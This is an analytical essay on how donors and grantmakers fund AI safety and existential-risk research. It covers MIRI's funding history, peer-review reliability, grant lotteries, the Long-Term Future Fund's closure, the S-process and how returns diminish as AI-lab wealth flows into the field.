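Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on a research programme that was unlikely to reduce the risk much. It compared the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. But the selection deliberately favoured work by newer staff. MIRI had also predicted that, without much more time to discuss the work, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about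 these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

Despite its "strong reservations", Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It thought its assessment might be wrong, and few other people were working on the problem. MIRI had described the difficulty of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, and Open Philanthropy's advisers thought this deserved some reward. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, the sum that would have let MIRI expand as fast as possible.

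In a 2016 discussion titled *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a critic doubted that MIRI's results justified spending $2 million a year. He bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, on Open Philanthropy's next review.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The views of Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical on balance, but it now had better grounds for thinking the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

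A committee set the size of the later grants. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $2.65 million in 2019, and wrote that it saw the advantages and drawbacks much as before. In 2020 it gave $7.7 million for the same reasons, bringing the four grants to a total of $14.6 million. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy would now cover roughly 60% of MIRI's expected spending for two years.

Eight months after announcing that grant, MIRI published *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), which quotes its director, Nate Soares, as saying that MIRI's main research project, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main focus. After almost four years, Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. If the engineer funded the mathematician because of the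 threat alone, she would take for granted, among other things, that the mathematician could do the work well, that the problem was solvable, and that the theory was right.

MIRI's concern about AI has stayed much the same since 2003, but its plan and its budget have changed a great deal:

| Period | Main activity | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Building communities interested in rationality and existential risk | About $500,000 in 2011 |
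| 2013–2016 | Mathematical theory of reliable AI | $1.65 million in 2015 |
| 2017–2020 | New research, mostly unpublished | $7.7 million in 2020 |
| 2023 onwards | Campaigning for governments to halt the race to superhuman AI | $7.1 million in 2025 |

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives two reasons for the latest change. MIRI's leaders think that nobody, including themselves, has made enough progress on the technical problem, and that governments now seem more likely to act. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote because she thought MIRI was better suited to research. According to MIRI (2025), about seven people worked on communications by late 2025, and their main project had been promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

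Donors have supported the new plan. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from a fundraiser, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Together these gifts would cover more than two years of spending at MIRI's 2025 rate. A donor who agrees with MIRI about the threat now has to judge whether MIRI can influence governments, and reviews of its mathematics will not help much.

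### What hindsight supports

Karnofsky was right about the organisation, as Muehlhauser confirmed. His doubts about the theory have also held up well. Developers train today's leading AI systems on huge amounts of data and do not give them a goal worked out mathematically in advance. The failure of the 2017 project is weaker evidence for his view, because the project pursued a different line of research from the one he criticised in 2012.

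Muehlhauser was closer to the truth about tools and agents. AI companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because customers find them useful. Karnofsky had acknowledged that people might build agents in a race for power, but he expected tools to remain the normal form of software.

The strongest point in the institute's favour is its influence on others, which neither man put at the centre of the dispute. Open Philanthropy wrote that its early conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to investigate the risk from AI and eventually make it a priority. MIRI, which was spending about $500,000 a year in 2011, therefore helped persuade a far larger funder to enter the field. It also inspired or assisted other researchers. Much of this influence came from its writing and community-building, which Karnofsky thought had little to do with its goals.

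An early donor who gave because of the mathematics may therefore have done a lot of good for the wrong reason. It is hard to say how much, since Open Philanthropy might have become interested in AI anyway. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem or more reluctant to work on it.

The outcome does not settle whether the donations were wise at the time, because a project with only a 10% chance of success can still be worth funding. But a donor in early 2011 could have learned from one conversation that the institute had no immediate plans for more money, and could have waited a year to see whether its new management was an improvement.

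### Researchers who think their own work is crucial

Jonah Sinick, who also commented on GiveWell's post about the Singularity Summit, worried about how the institute's staff saw themselves. In a 2010 essay on the importance of self-doubt, he argued that people interpret new evidence in whatever way flatters them most. He used himself as an example, because at school he had believed for a time that he was destined to save the human race. Yudkowsky had written that people should take no pride in confessing their biases. Sinick disagreed because he thought that without such pride, people would have no incentive to notice their biases.

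Sinick suspected that Yudkowsky considered himself one of the most important people in history. He thought nobody could have good reason to believe this about themselves before visibly changing humanity's fate. He quoted a reader who said that such a belief made the institute much less likely to be productive. Sinick became less confident in his suspicion when someone pointed him to an essay in which Yudkowsky doubted his own abilities. In 2014, Sinick added a note saying that he regretted the post's tone and that its criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

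His general argument is still useful to donors. Suppose 1 in 100 researchers on a threat is doing crucial work, and 90% of that group believe their work is crucial. If 30% of the other researchers believe the same about their own work, a researcher with this belief has only a 3% chance of being right. A donor would learn even less from this belief in a field where the pay is low and few outsiders take the subject seriously, because hardly anyone would stay without believing their work was crucial.

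It would be unfair to judge researchers harshly for believing their work is extremely important, because someone who really had found a way to prevent extinction would be right to believe it. But someone who believes this has more to lose by admitting a mistake, and might keep raising money for a plan that no longer makes sense. Donors can learn more from what researchers do when their work goes badly than from how important they think it is. Soares, for example, told donors that MIRI's favourite project had failed, and MIRI chose not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled.

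### When only one group works on a problem

Some donors accept all these doubts but still think that if a problem matters enormously and only one group is working on it, they should fund that group. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning in 2012.

Being the only group working on the problem supports just one of the five claims, that nobody else would do more good with the money. If that claim is certain and the other four still have a 50% chance each, the chance that all five hold rises from about 3% to about 6%. The donor could also fund something outside the problem, such as malaria nets, or keep the money until a better group appears.

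Waiting can do more good than giving now. Suppose the engineer's $120,000 would do one unit of good if she gave it to the only group today. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance of a group three times as good in three years, and that the delay makes her donation do 20% less good. If no better group appears, she can still fund the existing one. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.6 units. If the other assumptions hold, she should wait if the chance of a better group is more than 1 in 8.

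The reply is stronger when the group would close while the engineer waited, because its trained staff might scatter and leave her with nobody to fund in three years. It is also stronger when a small grant would show whether an approach works, since later donors could use the result. If the catastrophe might come soon, money she saves for a better group could arrive too late. In each case, she still needs some reason to think that the group does more good than harm.

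Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI despite doubts about MIRI's work, partly because there were few other groups to fund. But it decided only after a long review, and gave a third of what MIRI needed to expand as fast as possible.

In 2012 a reader asked Karnofsky how likely a better organisation was to appear within five or ten years if the Singularity Institute's donors saved their money. Good alternatives appeared within three years. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, invited researchers to apply for grants to make AI safer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*, $6 million was not enough to fund all the promising proposals. A donor who had waited, as Karnofsky advised, could now choose among many researchers. But the Singularity Institute had persuaded some of the people who were interested in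 AI safety, so if all its donors had waited, there might have been fewer good proposals to fund.

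## How funders choose individual researchers

Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours reviewing MIRI's research alone, and few grantmakers can look at an applicant that closely. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten received 654 grant applications that year and funded 42. At 100 hours each, one person working full-time would have needed more than 30 years to review them. Funders therefore need quicker methods, and the best evidence on how well these work comes from medical research.

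### People or projects

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to pay for three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the money and advised him to drop the third project. He instead spent nearly all his effort on it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result.

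Capecchi's success alone does not show that reviewers are usually wrong. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells his story, then compares scientists funded by NIH with scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder. NIH usually pays for a defined project for three to five years and is reluctant to renew a grant that has produced little. HHMI chooses "people, not projects". It appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction, and treats them leniently at their first review. If it drops them, it keeps funding them for two more years.

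HHMI picks scientists who are already outstanding, so comparing them with ordinary NIH grantees would not isolate the effect of HHMI's funding. Azoulay and his co-authors could not get a list of the runners-up, so they compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields who still depended on NIH funding.

They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as age, sex, type of laboratory, past funding and number of highly cited papers. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI scientists, so one with an estimated 50% chance of appointment counted four times as much as one with a 20% chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any lasting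 difference in talent between the groups.

Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and nearly twice as many that ranked among the 1% most cited. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Freedom to take risks would produce more highly cited papers and more poorly cited ones, but the increase in poorly cited papers would be hard to explain if HHMI had merely picked better scientists.

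The evidence is still weaker than an experiment would provide. HHMI's judges may have noticed promise that the data do not capture. Its scientists also had more money than NIH grantees, and published no more papers per dollar. The blog Nintil suspects that the effect is too large to be true and doubts that the method would work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues also say it is unclear how easily anyone could expand the programme.

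Many applicants for existential-risk research funding are beginners, whereas HHMI looked for people who had already had a big success independently of their supervisors. A funder who backs a 24-year-old with no publications is also funding a person, but has much less to go on. The closest parallel to HHMI's approach is the funding of established researchers such as John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* grant report lists $50,000 to support his research. Four years later, another funder recommended $258,000 for whatever research he chose to lead.

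A funder's patience may matter as much as the freedom it gives researchers. The HHMI scientists began to pull ahead of the comparison group only four or five years after their appointment. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a new American programme, Moonshots, that gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to compete for a $10 million round, and compares it to a startup accelerator. Six months may be enough for a team to show that it can build a prototype, but Capecchi would probably have lost a competition judged on his first six months of work.

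### How far reviewers agree

In an experiment published in 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 scientists to assess 25 cancer research proposals using NIH-style review. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same proposal were no closer together than scores for two different proposals. This shows that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, but the experiment didn't test whether they can identify bad ones, because all 25 had won NIH funding, some at the second attempt.

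The machine-learning conference now known as NeurIPS ran a similar test in 2014. Two committees independently judged the same 166 papers and disagreed on 26% of them. Had they accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. The second committee rejected more than half of the papers that the first one accepted.

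Scores can still be informative when reviewers disagree this often. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 projects that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After allowing for the researchers' previous records, they found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. A study of only 25 proposals could easily miss an effect of this size. Papers on fashionable subjects also attract more citations, so reviewers may partly be predicting what their colleagues will like.

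Existential-risk funders require finer judgements than these reviewers could reliably make. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received over 800 applications to the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. A group of funders concerned with nuclear war chose 12 projects from nearly 500, according to the Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). When a funder accepts one application in 40, many of those it rejects are probably about as good as some it accepts.

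### The case for partial lotteries

Some funders settle near-ties by drawing lots. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this for one type of grant since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation has done it for close decisions since 2021.

Suppose a funder has 100 applications and money for 10. Its reviewers agree that 5 are excellent and 50 are poor, but they cannot rank the other 45. The funder pays for the 5 excellent ones and draws lots among the 45 for the remaining 5 places, so each of them has a 1 in 9 chance.

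Drawing lots for the middle group saves reviewers from long arguments over differences they cannot see, and prevents them from settling those arguments in favour of people they know. It also gives a funder better evidence of what its grants achieved, because the funder can compare the later work of winners and losers who were separated only by chance. Azoulay and his co-authors needed statistical adjustments because HHMI had not drawn lots.

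Another argument concerns the time that applicants waste. Bak-Coleman imagines a fellowship that pays for one year of research and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together they lose 300 working days, more than the fellowship provides. If Astral Codex Ten's 654 applicants also spent a day each, and its 42 grants each paid for half a year of work, the applications took about a seventh as much time as the grants funded. A lottery would save some of that time only if the funder also asked for shorter applications, which it could do without a lottery.

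Lotteries look worse when a few projects matter far more than the rest. If the reviewers' favourites in the middle group are twice as likely to produce a breakthrough as the others, choosing at random loses much of the expected value, even though most of the favourites will fail. A lottery could also pick a project that makes a catastrophe more likely, so someone would have to screen the entries for danger before the draw.

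### Judging a funder whose projects mostly fail

Karnofsky popularised the term "hits-based giving" in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy to describe funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. This approach suits research in which results vary enormously from person to person. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* guessed that, among AI safety researchers who all seem exceptional, the best may achieve 10,000 times as much as the worst. If that guess is even roughly right, one grant could be worth more than all of a funder's other grants combined.

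When hits are rare, it is hard to tell a good funder from a bad one by their results. Suppose 4% of one funder's grants become hits, compared with 2% of another's. If each makes 50 grants, the worse funder will have at least as many hits about 39% of the time. With 820 grants each, that would happen only about 1% of the time.

Few funders make 820 grants, and it may take a decade to recognise the hits. Until then, a donor has to look at how the funder makes its decisions. Funders who practise hits-based giving expect many failures, but bad judgement also produces them, so a funder can use the theory to excuse any result. Donors can guard against this by asking funders to write down in advance what would count as a hit and how many they expect.

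### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 and announced its closure in August 2026. By then it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Donors paid into the fund, and a small team of managers, most of whom had other jobs in the field, chose the recipients.

In one early round, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers chose grants through independent votes and discussion, according to the fund's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019). They had already closed applications when an unexpected gift of about $715,000 arrived, so they reopened them for two more weeks. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout record shows that 21 recipients shared $875,150. Without the gift, most of them might have received nothing, regardless of how the managers judged their work.

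At first the managers published long explanations of their choices. By the end of 2021 they were making more grants and had less time, so they cut most explanations to a sentence. That year Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, looked up what had happened to 23 of the fund's grants from 2018 and 2019. He judged that about half had gone as well as expected or better, and found too little information to judge roughly a quarter. This is a respectable record for speculative grants. But the exercise was quick, and a count of successes is weak evidence about a fund whose value may depend on two or three recipients.

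Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explains its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, from EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that runs donation funds. He writes that few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, whereas several now make them in large numbers. He also thinks that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with research to develop deep views of their own, and that he and the other managers have better uses for their time.

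His remaining reason was legal. When one American charity pays another, it can largely rely on the recipient's charitable status. When it pays an individual, it has to establish for itself that the work is charitable and the person spends the money on it. Grants to companies and to work close to politics raise similar problems. Parikh says many of the grants that most excited him were of these kinds, took disproportionate time, and created risks for the Centre. He found himself considering only grants the Centre could easily handle. He thinks the Centre's caution is reasonable but did not want to keep working under it.

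Other funders avoid this problem by paying a charity that agrees to oversee the researcher. For example, Wentworth's $258,000 was to go to Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs websites and events for people in the field.

The managers planned to spend $2.8 million, about three-quarters of the fund's remaining money, on existing applicants and similar projects. The other $0.9 million or so would go to a new Transformative AI Fund, also run by EA Funds. They chose a new name because donors had trusted particular people, and they thought a new team should earn its own reputation.

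The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. It mainly supports new projects in AI safety and governance, and it will consider work on pandemics or nuclear war only where AI is involved. Most grants will be below $150,000. EA Funds thinks that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether someone can try out an idea, and that larger funders rarely make grants that small. The engineer's $120,000 would fund nearly five grants of that size.

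EA Funds argues that most donors achieve more through a fund than by choosing recipients themselves. Donors working alone mostly hear about organisations with communications staff, which tend to need their money least. A fund that has seen thousands of applications also knows more about what usually goes wrong. EA Funds is asking for donations, so it has an interest in saying this, but it concedes that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities on their own. It has promised quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026, and asks donors to judge it by those.

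### The S-process

The S-process lets donors divide their trust among several people, rather than placing it all in one team as they do when they give to a fund. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The "S" stands for "simulation". Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been SFF's main donor. In 2026 Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons, which opens a version of the process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

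A round on Lightcone Commons works like this:

1. Applicants explain what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, and add some practical details. Evaluators can also recommend people who have not applied.
2. Each evaluator ranks the projects and states how much each should receive before the next one becomes an equally good use of money.
3. Each funder makes a similar list of evaluators. For example, she might send her first $80,000 wherever Rosa recommends and split the rest between Rosa and Ivan. She can also put projects directly on her list.
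4. The software works down the lists. When several funders want to support the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets.
5. Funders see where their money would go and can change their lists. The round ends when all of them approve, and they then have two months to pay.

Suppose the engineer brings $120,000 and relies on Rosa, while a richer donor brings $240,000 and relies on Ivan. Rosa wants to give an AI theorist up to $90,000 and then a virus-monitoring project up to $100,000. Ivan wants to give the theorist up to $150,000 and then a policy group up to $120,000.

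Both evaluators want the theorist to have the first $90,000, so the funders share that sum in proportion to their budgets. The engineer pays $30,000 and the donor pays $60,000. Only Ivan wants the theorist to have the next $60,000, so the donor pays all of it. Each funder then spends what is left on the next project:

| Project | Engineer pays | Donor pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI theorist | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
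| Virus monitoring | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Policy group | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Without this arrangement, each funder would do better to wait for the other. If the engineer gave first, she would spend $90,000 on the theorist and have only $30,000 left for virus monitoring. If she waited until the donor had given the theorist $150,000, she could give virus monitoring the full $100,000. If both waited, the theorist might run out of money.

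Rosa could still cheat by leaving the theorist off her list. The donor would then pay the whole $150,000, and the policy group would lose $30,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system to some extent, but he thinks it would be obvious. Funders and evaluators can normally see one another's rankings, so the donor might ask why Rosa had left out a researcher she used to praise.

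Applicants can also influence the result by asking for more. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's version, recommenders draw a curve showing how the value of each extra dollar falls as a project receives more. In a 2021 round, the software drew this as a straight line by default, which put applicants with modest plans at a disadvantage. If an applicant could use at most $200,000, the dollar after the first $100,000 would appear to be worth half as much as the first dollar. If the applicant persuaded the recommender that it could use $1 million, the same dollar would appear to be worth 90% as much.

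### One enthusiast or an average

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable, according to the fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. Under this process, Capecchi's third project would have needed only one enthusiastic recommender with a budget.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round shows how much can depend on one part of a panel. Twelve recommenders advised Tallinn in three groups, and the software also simulated a recommender who held the average of everyone's views. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations. The group concerned with individual freedom recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, the main group recommended $46,000, and the third group and the simulated recommender recommended nothing.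 The recommenders probably disagreed less than these figures suggest, because a recommender has little reason to spend money on an organisation that others have already funded.

Relying on enthusiasts is risky because the person most excited about a project may be the one who has overestimated it most. If each of six evaluators has a 5% chance of badly overrating a useless project, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them will. The same reasoning applies to dangerous projects, which can do worse than waste money. Lightcone Commons gives nobody a veto, so if five evaluators think an experiment would help terrorists and the sixth thinks it would save the world, the sixth can still recommend it. A funder who wants big successes should listen to enthusiasts but give much more weight to objections when a mistake could do serious harm.

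Lightcone Commons expected its first round to distribute $15–25 million, including about $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. By mid-November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided the grants, but nobody can yet know how the research will turn out. Tallinn has also continued to use the older fund, which planned to give away $20–40 million in 2026, according to Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*

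### When funders and applicants know each other

Two of the recommenders in the 2025 round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, which was recommended for $1.6 million. Both sat in the main group, which recommended only $46,000 of that amount. In an earlier round, the fund's rules required recommenders to declare conflicts of interest at the start and vote on how to treat them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not otherwise join the discussion or direct money to it.

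Conflict-of-interest rules work well for employers and spouses, but less well for old friends, former colleagues and people who hope to apply to one another for money next year. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 chose to remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whom they know.

The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund raised the same problem. Habryka was one of its managers, and he also runs and evaluates for Lightcone Commons, which was due to distribute about $2 million of the fund's remaining money. Lightcone agreed to waive its usual 5% fee, about $100,000, to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A reader commented on the announcement that a bigger issue than the fee was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

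Excluding everyone who knows an applicant would also do damage, because those people often have the best information. Astral Codex Ten turned down some good ideas in 2025 partly because of complicated conflicts of interest. Strangers are easier to fool, and may be more impressed by a confident applicant with a polished proposal than by a shy one with a better idea. Rich donors often solve the problem by relying on someone they already trust, who may know nothing about viruses or AI. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oli says that these donors fear anyone else would take a share of the money, and that even 5% would come to many millions of dollars.

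Publishing the reasons for each grant is a cheaper safeguard. The website grantmaking.ai, which launched a $1 million round of small grants in 2026, lets anyone share evaluations of AI safety projects, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. Public evaluations make favouritism easier to notice, but they may also make reviewers more polite, since reviewers meet applicants at conferences.

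Payment can bias evaluators too. On Lightcone Commons, they receive 2% of the money that funders send through them, so an evaluator who attracts $1 million earns $20,000. They are paid for persuading funders this quarter, but the quality of the research may not become clear for years. The platform partly corrects for this in its fast grants, which selected people can make without waiting for a round. It encourages funders to give these people bigger budgets if later evaluators rate their past grants highly. But if those evaluators belong to the same circle as the grantmakers, they may make the same mistakes.

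### Whether judges can predict good research

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, while *TASTE* estimates that a human would agree 77% of the time.

A judge who picks the better of two proposals 77% of the time would be useful to a funder. Suppose eight proposals compete in a knockout tournament. If the judge is equally accurate in every round, the best proposal has about a 46% chance (0.77³) of winning all three of its contests. Its chance is 22% if the judge is 60% accurate, and 12.5% if coin tosses decide each contest.

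The model's advantage over coin tosses may not be real. It agreed with the experts on about 55 of the 92 pairs, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 4% of the time. It was also the best of several models, which makes it more likely that its score was luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one scored below it. Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators AI tools to help with applications. These tools may be good at summarising a proposal or checking its budget, but these test results are a reason not to let them choose the winners.

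The 77% figure should also be interpreted cautiously, because it measures agreement with experts rather than success. The experts who rejected Capecchi's third project were unanimous. Researchers who have read the same essays and worked in the same few offices could agree closely and still be wrong about which research will matter.

Testing judges against results takes longer but is possible. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) proposes that reviewers explicitly forecast a project's possible outcomes. A funder could then check after three years whether the events to which a reviewer gave a 20% chance had happened about a fifth of the time. The rarest successes would be too few to test anyone on, but there would soon be enough smaller ones, such as a researcher finishing the project or another group using the results. When the engineer chooses between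 Rosa and Ivan, she should ask to see their old forecasts before she reads their new recommendations.

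## What an additional donation achieves in 2026

Premise 7 is that the engineer's money adds to what would happen anyway. This was easy to believe in 2017, when donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 a single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Its main funders are still Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

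The engineer's $120,000 would have raised the field's income by 1.3% in 2017, but it would add about 0.01% to what Coefficient alone plans to spend in 2026.

### Money paid and money promised

Two AI companies have created much larger fortunes for charity, but little of this money has reached recipients yet. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times. Nearly all its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, which has not listed its shares, so the foundation cannot quickly turn much of that wealth into grants.

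In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", its name for protecting society from the risks of AI. It had already promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience without giving a date, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Zaremba reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the resilience programme was completing more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so only some of its money will go to existential risk.

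Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The broadcaster KSL reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares, and about half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

Another 5% of the shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic will own the fund outright and may use it to support charities and to pay particular groups of people directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund, the matching programme and the founders' pledges together cover roughly 20% of the company.

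Some of these promises are much firmer than others:

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, AI safety, 2025 | Over $400 million | Paid |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes, 2025 | About $41 million | Awarded |
| Coefficient, AI safety, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Planned |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes, year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Publicly committed |
| OpenAI Foundation, health and AI resilience | $25 billion | Committed, with no date |
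| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion in shares | Committed, but Anthropic keeps control |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion in shares | Pledged, but not legally binding |

The value of the shares could also change. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. The pledges were worth three times as much by November, and could lose value just as quickly. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

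Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that the two companies' wealth could fund $37–100 billion of giving a year. In Asterisk's discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient, says he thinks roughly $40 billion is reasonable, assuming $400 billion of assets and donors who give away 10% a year. The political theorist Rob Reich replied that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, which would produce $4–6 billion from the same assets.

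These figures cover all causes. If 5% of the money went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year under Berger's assumptions but only $200–300 million under Reich's.

### Diminishing returns

If funders pay for the best projects first, each extra dollar does less good than the one before. A common way to model this is to assume that value grows with the logarithm of spending. If S is the field's yearly spending and k is a constant,

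value = k × ln S, and the value of the next dollar = k / S.

Each doubling of the budget then adds the same amount of good, and halves the worth of the next dollar. The table shows what this means for someone who has donated $50,000 every year since 2017:

| Yearly spending on AI safety | $50,000 as a share of it | Good done, compared with 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million (2017) | 0.56% | 1 |
| $400 million (Coefficient alone, 2025) | 0.0125% | 1/44 |
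| $1 billion (Coefficient alone, planned for 2026) | 0.005% | 1/111 |
| $3 billion (if another $2 billion arrives) | 0.0017% | 1/333 |

She would have to give about $5.6 million in 2026 to do as much good as her $50,000 did in 2017. Including other funders would raise that amount.

Diminishing returns also reduce the estimated effect of $1 billion of research as the field grows. Suppose that amount lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 when the field already spends $1 billion. If the field already spent $5 billion, it would lower the risk by only about 1 in 380,000. With a constant risk of 20% per century, the cost per life saved would rise from $2,000 to $7,600, which is more than GiveWell's charities need to save a life.

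The logarithmic model is an assumption. If the value of the next dollar is instead inversely proportional to the square root of spending, the $50,000 still does about a tenth as much good as in 2017. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, said that its technical AI safety grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 while doing about the same good per dollar. Under the logarithmic model, the last dollar in 2025 should have done less than a third as much good as in 2024. But Hazell was describing grantmakers' own judgements of recent grants, and most of the results were not yet known.

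Three things could offset the fall. First, research may have become more useful since 2017, because researchers can now test their ideas on real powerful AI systems instead of imagined ones. To offset the fall completely in the model, this change would have to multiply k by 111.

Donors can also look for projects that large funders handle badly. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it spends on AI safety for Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In the model, that is like giving to a field that spends $200–500 million a year instead of $1 billion, which is still less cost-effective than giving in 2017.

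The largest offset may come from uneven funding within the field. A $50,000 donation to a branch that receives only $2 million a year increases its budget by 2.5%, a larger share than the same donation added to the whole field's budget in 2017. However, the branch may receive little money because its projects are bad.

### Too few grantmakers and organisations

Coefficient's technical AI safety team had only three people investigating grants in late 2025. Hazell guessed that no more than 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he says, the money would usually stay in an account for another year.

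The engineer might therefore consider applying. Thirty million dollars is 250 times her yearly donation, but she would mostly be bringing the spending forward rather than adding to it. If a year's delay makes the money 10% less useful, avoiding that delay is worth $3 million. If the runner-up for the job would have directed two-thirds as much, her contribution falls to $1 million, about eight times her donation. These figures come from an employer that needs applicants, and 80,000 Hours, which published them, gets most of its funding from Coefficient. 80,000 Hours also warns that these jobs are hard to get.

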